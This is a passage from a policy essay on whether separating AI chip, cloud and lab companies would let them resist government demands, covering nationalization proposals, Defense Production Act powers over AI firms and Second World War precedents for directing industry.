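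Those two columns probably overstate how often firms would block the government in a real emergency, because they hold each firm's average willingness to refuse at 20%. A new statute with criminal penalties, or a war, would lower it for every firm. If it fell to 2%, three separate firms without substitutes would block the government about 6% of the time, and six firms about 0.1% of the time. The three separate firms would still be three times as likely to block the government as one integrated firm, but the chance would be small.

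### Whether firms refuse independently and whether others can replace them

Which view is right therefore depends mostly on whether companies refuse independently and whether the government can replace a company that refuses. Their refusals may not be independent, because the same order can go to every company at once and the same fear of losing business can affect them all, as when all three major American telegraph companies handed international cables to the government after the Second World War. Shared investors also make companies more likely to decide alike. A separation law that ended cross-shareholdings, such as Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic, would make the companies somewhat more independent, but it would not protect them from a common threat.

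Companies that the government could easily replace would do better to refuse together, but antitrust law can make that risky. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that a group of lawyers in Washington, D.C., had broken the law by jointly refusing court-appointed work until the city raised their fees. Companies that refused on principle rather than for money would have a better defense, but their lawyers would probably still tell them to decide separately.

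How easily a government can replace a company varies by layer of the AI supply chain. Several labs have models good enough for most government purposes, and the Pentagon could turn to Anthropic's rivals when Anthropic refused its terms in early 2026. Only a few companies run large clouds, and TSMC has almost no rivals in leading-edge chip manufacturing. But chipmakers, the hardest suppliers to replace, would struggle to stop a government quickly by refusing to supply it, because the chips already in data centers would keep working.

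Replacement also takes time. Engineers have to move software to a different model or cloud and test it, and for secret work the new supplier needs security clearance. If a substitute takes a year to get ready and a crisis lasts two weeks, the government may be unable to replace a company before the crisis ends.

Many reformers want to separate the layers and also to have more competitors in each one, for good economic reasons. These aims conflict when a government needs only one willing supplier per layer, because every additional competitor makes a refusal easier to get around unless the competitors are also prepared to refuse.

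## The view that government should join the companies together

Some people want the government to put the AI companies under public direction, which is what the advocates of separation fear. National security writers argue that private labs cannot guard a technology as dangerous as a nuclear weapon, and socialists argue that a handful of billionaires should not own it. The two groups disagree about what the government should do with the companies afterwards.

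### The case from national security

Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI employee whom Cheng was answering, made the security case in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI to be much smarter than people by about 2030 and to make the whole American arsenal obsolete soon afterwards. He compared leaving such a technology to startups to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb.

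Aschenbrenner thinks the risk of theft is almost reason enough to join the companies together. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, and a private company probably couldn't withstand the full effort of Chinese intelligence. Protection would require strict vetting and constant monitoring of researchers, work in secure facilities, and physical defense of the data centers. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a later study of how to secure a national program, claims that China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab already. If so, a merger would bring spies into the project unless the government found them first.

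The next reason is rivalry with China. A lead of a few months could decide a war, but competing labs could not easily use that lead to make their systems safer, because any lab that paused would lose ground to the others. A joint project could pool the West's chips and researchers, then give up part of its lead to pause for safety work.

Aschenbrenner also challenges the argument for dispersal by asking who should command such a system. He argues that a chief executive who controlled superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. He says the special boards meant to restrain lab executives failed their first test, apparently referring to the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in 2023. Courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have a much longer record. Americans rely on those institutions to control nuclear weapons, he argues, and nobody suggests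 giving several companies their own arsenals as a further check.

Altman has expressed some sympathy for the idea. In March 2026 he said "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.)

### How the companies would take part

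Aschenbrenner does not think the government would need to own the labs. The Pentagon might deal with them as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, through a joint venture of labs, cloud companies and the government. The labs would "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are Aschenbrenner's). A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. The project would also put the economy on a wartime footing to make GPUs, which would bring all three layers under a single direction.

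Aschenbrenner suggests keeping the project accountable by having the Senate confirm its key officials. The government would keep the military uses. Once the most dangerous period had passed, companies would return to civilian products, much as Boeing used what it had learned from building bombers to make the 707 airliner.

### The forecast and the events of 2026

Aschenbrenner predicted that frightening demonstrations of AI would make the mood in Washington somber around 2026 or 2027, and that the project would be under way between late 2026 and 2028. The first prediction has held up fairly well. Thierer notes in an article for the R Street Institute that calls for nationalization revived after Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was too powerful for immediate public release. By June the government was restricting access to new models.

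The government has not merged the companies or come close to creating a single research team at a secure site. On September 29 the White House presented an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026). Five days later Donald Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies (CBS News, 2026). The force is to coordinate among AI companies, the government, consumers and religious groups, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to lead US AI developments*.

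The US government compares its Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. Trump launched the program in November 2025 to apply AI to scientific research. The Chinese news site Huxiu reports in *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026) that the Energy Department chose 278 projects in July from more than 5,000 applications. Universities lead 168 of them and companies only 19. The federal commitment of just over $5 billion is far less than the trillions Aschenbrenner expected, and the program spreads money among hundreds of institutions instead of merging the labs.

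The forecast could still come true, since its window runs to 2028. Aschenbrenner's claim that the leading labs will merge is a better test of it than his claim that the government will become heavily involved "in one form or another", which almost any outcome would satisfy.

### One project or several

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine whether governments should merge the companies. They weigh racing and security against the concentration of power, and they see a much weaker case for a merger on racing and security grounds than Aschenbrenner does.

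A merger would reduce racing among Western labs, but regulation might do that too. Competition also gives labs reasons to expose one another's failings and publish safety research. The effect on the race with China is unclear. Pooled computing power might lengthen the American lead, but bureaucracy and a loss of competing ideas might shorten it. China might also respond by pooling its own labs, or try to slow the Americans by blockading Taiwan.

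The effect on security is similarly uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and better access to government protection. But it would also be a more valuable target, and it might grow to have more people and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined. Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle why the government could not secure several labs, though they say they are not experts on this.

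They are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. A single project would lose the rivals that could expose its wrongdoing and have less reason to sell its best systems to the public. It would also be closer to the government, because a president can work more closely with one lab than with several. They tentatively conclude that a merger would probably do more harm than good.

The case for a single project depends largely on how likely a catastrophe is. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of disaster from misaligned AI (AI with goals its developers did not intend) below 10%, but acknowledge that many people put it higher. Those people can reasonably prefer a single project, because each additional frontier lab is another chance for a catastrophic mistake.

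They also deny that a merger is inevitable. Rising costs favor fewer projects, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects could split the revenue and both make a profit. A government that wants to be closely involved can use contracts instead of a merger. Aschenbrenner expects contracts too, so they disagree with him about whether the labs would remain rivals under contract.

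Hadshar and Davidson suggest a compromise in which the central project would carry out only safety tests and pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. This would restore some separation within the merged industry. But Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such limits would bind a project that had become very powerful, because it is easier to reverse rules than to remove a competitor.

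Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that comparing AI with nuclear weapons is steering AI policy off course. The AI Now Institute objects that promoting national monopolies does not necessarily make a country more competitive. A paper from the research organization RAND advises the United States to keep its options open because nobody knows how the next stage of AI will unfold. According to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, in *Import AI 473* (2026), its advice includes "break-glass" plans for a crisis. Such plans could let the government postpone a merger until it was clearly necessary, but an official who wanted control for other reasons could also use them to take it quickly.

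### The case for public ownership

Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, argues for nationalization from the left. Ackerman published *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) on October 30 and followed it three days later with *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), because some readers had taken the first column for a bailout plan. One reader pointed out that France had paid owners huge sums when it nationalized companies in the 1980s. Ackerman says the AI companies' owners "should get nothing, and consider themselves lucky to get it".

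Ackerman's argument starts with AI executives' own claims that AI is comparable to the atomic bomb and vital to national security. If they are right, Ackerman reasons, AI is too important to leave with a few very rich, unelected men, and the question is whether the public or the owners are sovereign. If they are exaggerating, the government can still hold the executives to what they said.

Ackerman had described a method a year earlier in *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, published in Forever Wars. Under this plan, when the AI bubble bursts and the companies ask for help, the government would use the Defense Production Act to set contract prices barely above confiscation, or put the companies into receivership. Ackerman concedes that the act may not allow outright nationalization, and proposes that Congress restore a power to requisition property, which it let lapse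 in 1953. Ackerman also has a very different purpose from Aschenbrenner, hoping that public control would turn the industry away from surveillance and war.

Senator Bernie Sanders proposes a public fund that would own 50% of the large AI companies. He argues that AI was built on people's books, songs, code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment (Fortune, 2026). A legal commentary in Reason (2026) objects that the plan would violate the Fifth Amendment's requirement to compensate owners. That objection would apply even more strongly to full confiscation.

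Socialists disagree about nationalizing AI. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that executives who predict mass unemployment from their own products can hardly call partial nationalization unfair. *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026), in the same magazine, replies that AI is a tool for cheapening labor and concentrating power, and would remain one under public ownership.

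### A public option

Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier share the senator's worry about concentrated wealth but think that government shareholding would make the problem worse. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), they argue that a government that profits from AI companies will want to protect those companies' profits. If the fund held Nvidia shares, its managers would push for chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. Norway's state fund owns large stakes in oil companies, and the two writers see no sign that this made the companies greener. They think it made the government more reluctant to act on climate change.

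They would instead tax the companies and have public institutions build and run AI models. The companies would stay private but would have to match or beat the public service to win customers. They cite the Swiss model Apertus as an example, admitting that it does not seriously compete with the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic but rating it far ahead on transparency. Researchers at Swiss universities built Apertus using existing public supercomputers and appropriately licensed data.

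A public option would give the state a model and the machines to run it on, without joining any private companies together. In the earlier calculation, this adds a substitute supplier that may never refuse. The danger is small while public models lag well behind private ones, but it would grow if they caught up, unless the institutions running them were independent enough to refuse.

Adam Thierer's objection applies more to the senator's plan than to this one. In the R Street Institute article, Thierer argues that markets discover which ideas work by letting many firms try, and that a government that co-owned AI systems would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support. Thierer also sees a threat to free speech, and would address the risks with broad taxes or general regulations. Sanders and Schneier can reply that their proposal leaves the market in place. Aschenbrenner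 would answer that central direction is temporary and that civilian products would return to the market. That answer is less reassuring, because nobody has said who would decide that the emergency was over.

### Who owns the companies and who gives them orders

These debates often confuse who should own the companies with who may give them orders. Aschenbrenner wrote that the project need not be a nationalization, but *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a critical look back at his forecasts, describes it as the largest peacetime nationalization of industry in American history.

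Representative Pramila Jayapal's plan shows that the two questions can have very different answers. It would license AI companies through federal charters like those of banks, separate them from the big technology platforms, and put union and public-interest representatives on their boards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

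| Proposal | Who would own the companies | Who could direct them |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's project | Mostly their present shareholders | A government chain of command |
| Ackerman's confiscation | The state | The federal government |
| Senator Sanders's fund | The public and private shareholders, half each | Boards with equal public representation |
| Public option | Private shareholders, alongside a public developer | Private managers, with public institutions running only the public models |
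| Jayapal's charters | Private shareholders, separate from the big platforms | Boards with union and public-interest members, under a federal license |

Ackerman's plan would violate a separation law unless the law exempted the government. Aschenbrenner's might comply if contracts rather than shared ownership held the project together. Jayapal's plan includes separation, but an administration that could threaten to revoke a lab's charter would have leverage over every lab.

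### What a later government would inherit

Even a lawful and well-run merger would give the next president control of an organization with the best models, the largest data centers and a staff used to taking orders. That president would not have to win over or threaten separate companies first. Ackerman's plan is especially open to this objection. It calls for using the president's increased power against the owners, and for threatening to add justices to the Supreme Court so that it abandons its 1952 ruling against Harry Truman's seizure of the steel mills. A president with the opposite aims could use the same powers and precedent.

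Ackerman can reply that the industry is already embedding itself in the security agencies, so private ownership does not keep AI away from a dangerous president. This argument has some merit, but a private company can at least refuse, as Anthropic did in early 2026.

Aschenbrenner replies that the armed forces could already seize power if they wanted to, and that the institutions which control nuclear weapons prevent them from doing so. But those institutions protect less well if AI can replace the people who might refuse to take part, as *AI-Enabled Coups* warned. Aschenbrenner accepts in a footnote that this is true of labs, where a chief executive could carry out a coup without the employees' help because AI would by then have replaced most of them.

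Control by several governments might reduce the danger. Forethought has since published *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), and in a Forethought interview Hadshar discussed Intelsat, the satellite consortium that the United States and its allies founded in 1964, as a model. If partner countries had real votes, a president would also need their consent. But the partners would have little protection if all the data centers were on American soil, where Aschenbrenner wants them.

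### What evidence would change minds

The security case is the easiest to test. The government could help several labs strengthen their defenses, then hire skilled attackers to try to steal the weights. If the attackers failed, the main reason for merging the labs would be much weaker. If they kept succeeding against the labs but failed against a single government site, Hadshar and Davidson would have to reconsider, since they list this among the ways they could be wrong. The same would be true if China proved unable to speed up in response to an American merger, or if rules against reckless racing failed.

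Ackerman's case would weaken if Congress imposed costly rules on the labs and enforced them, because that would show that the public can govern the owners without replacing them. Thierer's case would weaken if a public developer produced competitive models for several years without officials interfering in what the models said. Past emergencies would provide the most useful evidence on the fear of creating a ready instrument for later governments to misuse, by showing whether governments gave up control when the danger passed and whether their successors misused any control that remained.

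## What US law lets a president compel from AI companies

Most of what a president could lawfully order AI companies to do rests on the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in September 1950 for the Korean War. Three of its original seven titles remain. Title I covers priorities and allocations, Title III covers finance, and Title VII covers general matters such as collecting information and letting rival firms act jointly. Title II included a power to requisition property, which Congress let lapse in 1953. Congress repealed that title and three others in 2009, according to the notes in the U.S. Code (2023). A president can therefore use the Act to direct what a company does with its chips or models, but not to take ownership of them.

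The Defense Production Act defines "national defense" broadly. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) notes that presidents have used the Act for missiles and for deliveries of baby formula. Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, describes it as a general-purpose tool for presidents who want to intervene in the economy. Law professor Dan Farber's *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?* (2026) says that a truly socialist president would do well to read the Act carefully. The Act's policy statement encourages companies to spread their factories across the country so that one attack cannot destroy too many. It has no similar policy on spreading ownership, beyond "due consideration" for competition.

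### Rated orders

Section 101(a)(1) (*Priority in contracts and orders*, 50 U.S.C. 4511) lets the president require a company to accept a contract and perform it before any other. Agencies issued more than 2.5 million rated contracts and orders between fiscal years 2018 and 2024, according to government auditors cited in *Defense Production Act Lapse*, a note by the law firm Haynes Boone. The Pentagon uses two ratings, DO and DX, according to the defense trade association NDIA. DO orders take priority over commercial work, and DX orders take priority over both DO orders and commercial work. The supplier must comply even if this delays customers who ordered earlier, according to the Department of Energy's *Priorities and Allocations Program* (2026).

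A rating also passes down the supply chain. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), a company that receives a rated order must put the same rating on the orders it places to fill it, and its suppliers must do the same. If the Pentagon places a rated order with a lab, the lab must put the rating on its order for computing power from a cloud company, and the cloud company must put it on its order for extra chips from a chip designer. This applies even when the companies are separately owned, because the rating passes through the contracts between them.

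The rules on refusal are in the Code of Federal Regulations under *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (15 C.F.R. 700.13). A company must reject an order that it cannot fill by the requested date, or one that would delay an equally or more highly rated order it has already accepted. It may reject an order if:

- the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale or payment
- it does not supply the item or perform the service
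- it makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years

The last of these could protect a model that a lab uses only internally, or data centers a company has never rented out. But all three are default rules, and the Commerce Department can direct a company to accept an order anyway.

A company that willfully disobeys commits a crime under section 103 (50 U.S.C. 4513), punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company of this size, so the main deterrent is the risk of prison for executives who refuse. The government can also ask a court for an injunction.

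By contrast, section 707 (50 U.S.C. 4557) protects companies that obey an order under the Act from damages and penalties for anything that results from complying, even if a court later finds the order invalid. An executive who doubts that an order is lawful therefore takes much less legal risk by obeying it than by refusing.

This shield matters more in a separated industry, because a lab that is barred from owning data centers depends on contracts for computing. Section 707 lets a cloud company break those contracts without paying damages if a rated order takes the capacity. The shield might also weaken the separation law itself. If an order required two companies to do something the law forbade, such as running a data center jointly, they could argue that section 707 protected them from the separation law's penalties. Congress could prevent this by excluding those penalties from the shield.

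### Allocation

Section 101(a)(2) is broader than the power to issue rated orders, which move one buyer to the front of the queue. It lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities in any way, and on any conditions, that seem necessary or appropriate for national defense, including by deciding who may buy at all.

Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find under section 101(b) that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet defense needs without causing appreciable hardship in that market. GPUs are clearly a material, but cloud computing and access to a model may not be, since section 101(a) lists services separately from materials. The Act's definition of materials includes some services that accompany a product, so a court could decide either way.

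In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein cites a finding by James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, that officials had barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. The main recent exception was the coronavirus pandemic. In March 2020, five days after declaring a national emergency, Donald Trump found that protective equipment and ventilators met the test in section 101(b).

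In a newer example, Trump found on July 30, 2026 that recoverable critical minerals, such as those in battery scrap, were scarce and essential. The White House's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 101 of the Defense Production Act* (2026) is short and mostly repeats the statute's wording. A week later the Commerce Department published an order on two of these materials, shredded lithium-ion batteries and tungsten scrap. From August 27, American sellers had to make all their monthly sales of these materials to American buyers, as Rosenbaum, Tabor and colleagues explain in *BIS Imposes Critical Minerals Export Restrictions on Black Mass and Tungsten Waste* (2026). Companies can request exceptions, which the department intends to answer within 14 days. The public could comment until November 4, about ten weeks after the order took effect.

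This order is a useful model for AI chips because it shows how quickly an allocation can work. The government went from a finding to a binding order on a whole market in four weeks, without buying anything. The trade publication Skillings reports that the order also covers certain transfers between companies under common ownership, so an integrated company could not avoid it by keeping its sales in-house. But the order distinguishes only between American and foreign buyers. An order that gave one American cloud company GPUs and denied them to its rivals would be much more aggressive, and the rivals would have good reason to sue.

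### Money and information

Title III of the Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the president support companies financially but not compel them. Section 301 covers loan guarantees, section 302 covers loans, and section 303 covers purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies. Spending more than $50 million on one industrial shortfall under section 303 normally requires an act of Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Presidents can waive such conditions in an emergency, as Trump did for medical supplies in March 2020.

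The Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion in DPA funding for fiscal year 2027. That is less than the $34.5 billion that lenders committed to finance a single set of chips for Anthropic, so Title III could hardly pay for a leading lab's computing. It could still help a company substantially, and officials can choose which company to help for political reasons. In October 2026, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* reported that the latest money had gone to a pipeline to carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York.

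Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the president demand records and reports (section 705, 50 U.S.C. 4555). Joe Biden used this power in the 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, to make developers report on their training runs, safety tests and handling of model weights. Some Republicans called the requirement overreach. Officials can learn from such reports which companies have the chips and the best models, which they would need to know before writing any other order, but reporting gives them no control over a model.

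Title VII also authorizes a volunteer reserve of industry executives whom the government can call into service in an emergency. The government could use such a reserve to put managers from a chip designer, a cloud company and a lab in one federal office while their companies stayed separate.

### Voluntary agreements and the antitrust waiver

Rival companies that plan production together or divide up customers normally risk breaking antitrust law. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act (50 U.S.C. 4558) gives them a defense if the government sponsors the plan. The president must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense or its preparedness programs. The administration then consults the companies and approves an agreement, which the Justice Department and the FTC help develop and monitor.

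Under the 1991 amendments, the antitrust defense applies only if the president or a delegate authorized and actively supervised the agreement. The company has to prove this, and it loses the defense if its opponent shows that it acted in order to violate the antitrust laws.

The federal government considered using section 708 of the Defense Production Act for its pandemic response, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020). In a memorandum on June 11, 2026, Trump told Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that conditions might pose "a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. Section 708 requires a finding in these words. The memorandum concerned munitions and supply chains, but it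 shows how easily a president can make that finding.

AI companies have their own reasons to want protection from antitrust law. In 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that rival labs could discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver. The Associated Press described Amodei's request in a September report on chatbot subscribers who had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The subscribers alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development.

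A section 708 agreement could meet such a request. But it would require active government supervision, so officials would have a role in any joint work the labs wanted to do. An agreement that began with safety tests could later cover sharing computing power in a crisis. No company would have to merge or buy shares, so a separation law that dealt only with ownership would not apply. A law that also prohibited joint operations might apply, unless Congress allowed the section 708 defense against it.

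### What the government could have demanded of Anthropic

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms for using Claude, and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act if it didn't. In an analysis written that week, Rozenshtein argues that the government's legal authority depends on exactly what it demands.

**Priority access.** The government could require Anthropic to provide it with the same product as other customers, but before them. Rated orders ordinarily work this way, and agencies already use them for software and IT services. Rozenshtein considers the authority well established. Priority access would not have settled the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, because the Pentagon already had access to Claude and objected to the restrictions on its use.

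The government could demand the same Claude model without the contract terms that ruled out mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Officials could argue that the weights are unchanged and only the terms of sale differ, and could rely on the president's power under the Defense Production Act (DPA) to allocate services "upon such conditions" as seem necessary. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions are part of the service and that it offers nobody an unrestricted Claude, so the government is asking for a new product. It could add that a supplier may reject a buyer who refuses its regular terms, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Charlie Bullock, who has also analyzed how the DPA applies to AI, thought neither argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favors the government.

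**Forced retraining.** The government could order Anthropic to retrain its model to remove the safety restrictions. That order would be much harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product. Some agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency, have claimed the power to force companies to accept contracts for things those companies do not ordinarily make. Baker replies that Congress would have had to state such a power clearly, and did not. The government's best textual argument is that the Defense Production Act's definition of services includes developing a critical technology item.

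The major questions doctrine strengthens Baker's point. Under this doctrine, courts expect clear authorization from Congress before they let the executive exercise a power of vast economic or political significance. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court had recently used it to strike down most of Trump's emergency tariffs. The doctrine is less of an obstacle here than it was for the tariffs, because Congress clearly intended the DPA to let presidents direct industry. But it becomes more of an obstacle the further a demand goes beyond priority access to existing products.

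The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one such case, a magistrate judge in New York refused to order Apple to help because Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The government had relied on the All Writs Act, which fills procedural gaps. It would have a better argument under the DPA, which does grant a power to compel. Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment if training choices are a form of expression, but the courts have not settled this.

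The 2023 reporting order would make it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all. But Biden used only the power to collect information, so the order is weak evidence that a president can tell a lab what to build.

Rozenshtein and Bullock expected that Anthropic, if formally ordered, would comply under protest and immediately ask a court to block the order, which a judge can sometimes do within days. But the government might not have needed to win in court. Rozenshtein points out that a credible threat can change a company's behavior, and that legal uncertainty makes the threat more useful. Other leading labs had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work.

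### Three orders that would create one project

Suppose a president wants a single military AI project and issues three orders on the same day. The first requires a chip designer to sell half of its data-center GPUs to one named cloud company over the next year. The second requires that cloud company to reserve a large block of computing capacity for the project. The third requires a lab to supply its current model without usage limits, then train a new version for military planning on the reserved machines.

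| Order | Legal basis | Best objection | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer: sell half its GPUs to one cloud company | Allocation, after a finding of scarcity | Favors one American buyer over others | Fairly strong |
| Cloud company: reserve computing | Rated order | Cannot deliver by the requested date | Strongest |
| Lab: supply the current model without limits | Allocation "upon such conditions" | The limits are part of the product | Contested |
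| Lab: train a new version | Compelled contract | The lab does not sell this service | Weakest |

The cloud company has the weakest grounds for refusing, because it already rents out computing on standard terms to anyone who pays. It would have to displace commercial customers, but section 707 would protect it from their claims.

The order to the chip designer also has a fairly strong legal basis, because GPUs are an existing product and officials could easily show they are scarce. The main practical limit is that designers such as Nvidia do not make their own chips. An American order can redirect the chips Nvidia sells but cannot compel TSMC's factories in Taiwan to produce more.

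The order to train a new model has the weakest legal basis. It raises the doubts about new products, and section 101 also exempts employment contracts from the power to set priorities. The president could order the lab to do the work, but could not use that power to stop its researchers from resigning. The government might instead want a copy of the weights to run itself, but most leading American labs do not sell their weights, so an order for them would raise the same doubts. The requisition power that lapsed in 1953 would have been better suited to obtaining them.

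Together, the three orders would let the government make the decisions that a common owner would, without breaking a separation law that covered only ownership.

However, the government's legal power to compel is weakest over AI labs, which are also the easiest companies for it to replace. If the lab won its case against retraining, the government would still have the chips and computing, and could offer them to a willing rival. Its power is most secure over cloud computing and chip companies, which have few substitutes. In the earlier calculation, separation blocked a government more often when each layer had a firm it could not replace, but the DPA takes away much of those firms' legal power to refuse.

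A government with one willing lab might not need three orders. It could sign a rated contract with the lab, which would then have to pass the rating on to its cloud provider. The provider could not reject the order on the ground that it disapproved of the project, because the regulation does not list that as a reason for rejection.

### Whether the Act is still in force

Most of the DPA's powers expire unless Congress renews them. Congress has done so at least 53 times since 1950, and the powers have lapsed at least twice in the past 40 years, according to the Congressional Research Service. The second lapse began on September 30, 2025, and ended in November, when Congress revived the powers until January 30, 2026. A defense bill that December extended them to September 30, 2026.

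The stopgap funding law of September 2026 extended them again, from September 30 to December 11, 2026 (Section 2004, Congressional Record, 2026). The Senate passed the law 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. In early December 2026 the Act was still in force, but most of it was due to expire within days unless Congress acted. A House bill would extend it to 2031 and restrict Title I to declared emergencies.

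Four sections never expire:

- Section 104 (50 U.S.C. 4514) forbids certain actions, such as wage and price controls, without authorization from Congress.
- Section 707 (50 U.S.C. 4557) protects companies that comply with orders.
- Section 708 (50 U.S.C. 4558) covers voluntary agreements.
- Section 721 (50 U.S.C. 4565) lets the president review and block foreign takeovers.

A 1975 law also preserves the president's power under section 101(c) to direct materials, equipment and services toward domestic energy production. That power could matter to data centers waiting for turbines or transformers, but only if the president found that energy projects could not reasonably go ahead without it.

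A lapse would only partly restrain a president. Agencies could not issue new rated contracts, but companies would still have to perform existing ones. Haynes Boone adds that agencies could arguably place new rated orders under a rated umbrella contract signed before the lapse. Officials could also keep sponsoring agreements among willing companies. A lapse would mainly protect companies that had no rated contract and did not want one.

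### Other emergency powers

The Selective Service Act, better known for the military draft, also lets the president place compulsory orders for articles and materials that Congress has authorized for the armed forces (50 U.S.C. 3816). If a company refuses or fails to fill an order, the president can take possession of its plant and operate it, paying fair compensation. This power does not depend on renewing the DPA. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 11.6* lists it as a separate basis for giving defense programs priority. The section was written for factories, and it would fit a maker of chips or servers better than a lab that sells access to a model. But it comes closest to the lapsed requisition power, and a president could use it against a company that had already refused an order.

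Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. 606) lets the president close communications facilities or put them under government control, with compensation to their owners. The president must proclaim a war or a threat of war before using this power over wire communications, but other national emergencies are enough for radio. Congress wrote the law with telephone lines and transmitters in mind. Officials might argue that a data center's network connections count as wire communications, which would let them disconnect the center or take over its links, but using the law to take control of the computers inside would stretch it much further.

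The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 covers threats that come largely from abroad. After declaring an emergency, a president can block transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. AI companies have foreign investors, customers and suppliers, so this power could disrupt all three layers. It is poorly suited to ordering an American cloud company to work with an American lab. The tariff ruling also suggests that courts will resist broad readings of the Act.

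Officials already use export controls to decide which buyers can get advanced AI chips. A rule effective July 10, 2026, eased controls on the United Arab Emirates but limited access to these chips to approved entities, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status, with AI Chip Access Limited* (2026). The June controls on Anthropic's models showed that the government could apply similar rules to a lab. Export controls let officials block a sale or attach conditions to it, but not require a company to produce anything. However, the government can offer a license to a company that cooperates on other matters.

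## How the War Production Board and the Manhattan Project directed private companies

The allocation power in the Defense Production Act of 1950 dates from the Second World War. In March 1942 Congress let the president allocate scarce materials and facilities "in such manner, upon such conditions and to such extent" as he thought necessary. The wording appears in the War Production Board's *War Production in 1944*, and the 1950 Act repeats it almost exactly. Franklin Roosevelt gave the power to the War Production Board, a civilian agency he had created on January 16, 1942, according to the National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records*. By the time it closed in November 1945, the Board had directed the production of $185 billion worth of arms and supplies, according to the reference publisher EBSCO.

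Most of the production that the War Production Board directed came from companies that kept their own shareholders and managers. The Manhattan Project also relied on private contractors in the same years. The two programs are the largest American test of whether separate ownership slows a government determined to mobilize.

### Stopping car production

Donald Nelson, the Board's chairman, stopped the production of civilian cars. The last one came off the line on February 10, 1942, 25 days after Roosevelt created the Board, according to Gropman's *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*. The car industry had more than 1,000 primary contractors and tens of thousands of subcontractors in 44 states. General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, Packard and a few others went on to make more than half of the country's aircraft engines, 80% of its tanks and tank parts, and all of the Army's trucks. They did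 not have to merge to do this. War work was the only large business left to them once the Board had closed the civilian market.

The same companies had been much less cooperative in peacetime. The historian Paul Koistinen, whom Gropman quotes, argues that in 1940 and 1941 industry wanted to profit from growing civilian markets, feared being left with excess capacity, and "set the terms for cooperating" with Roosevelt. But the government was also badly prepared. A month after Pearl Harbor, William Knudsen, who ran the Board's predecessor, was still asking carmakers which of them could make machine guns. That story comes from Bruce Catton, a hostile source, but Gropman says that all his sources considered Knudsen's agency a failure.

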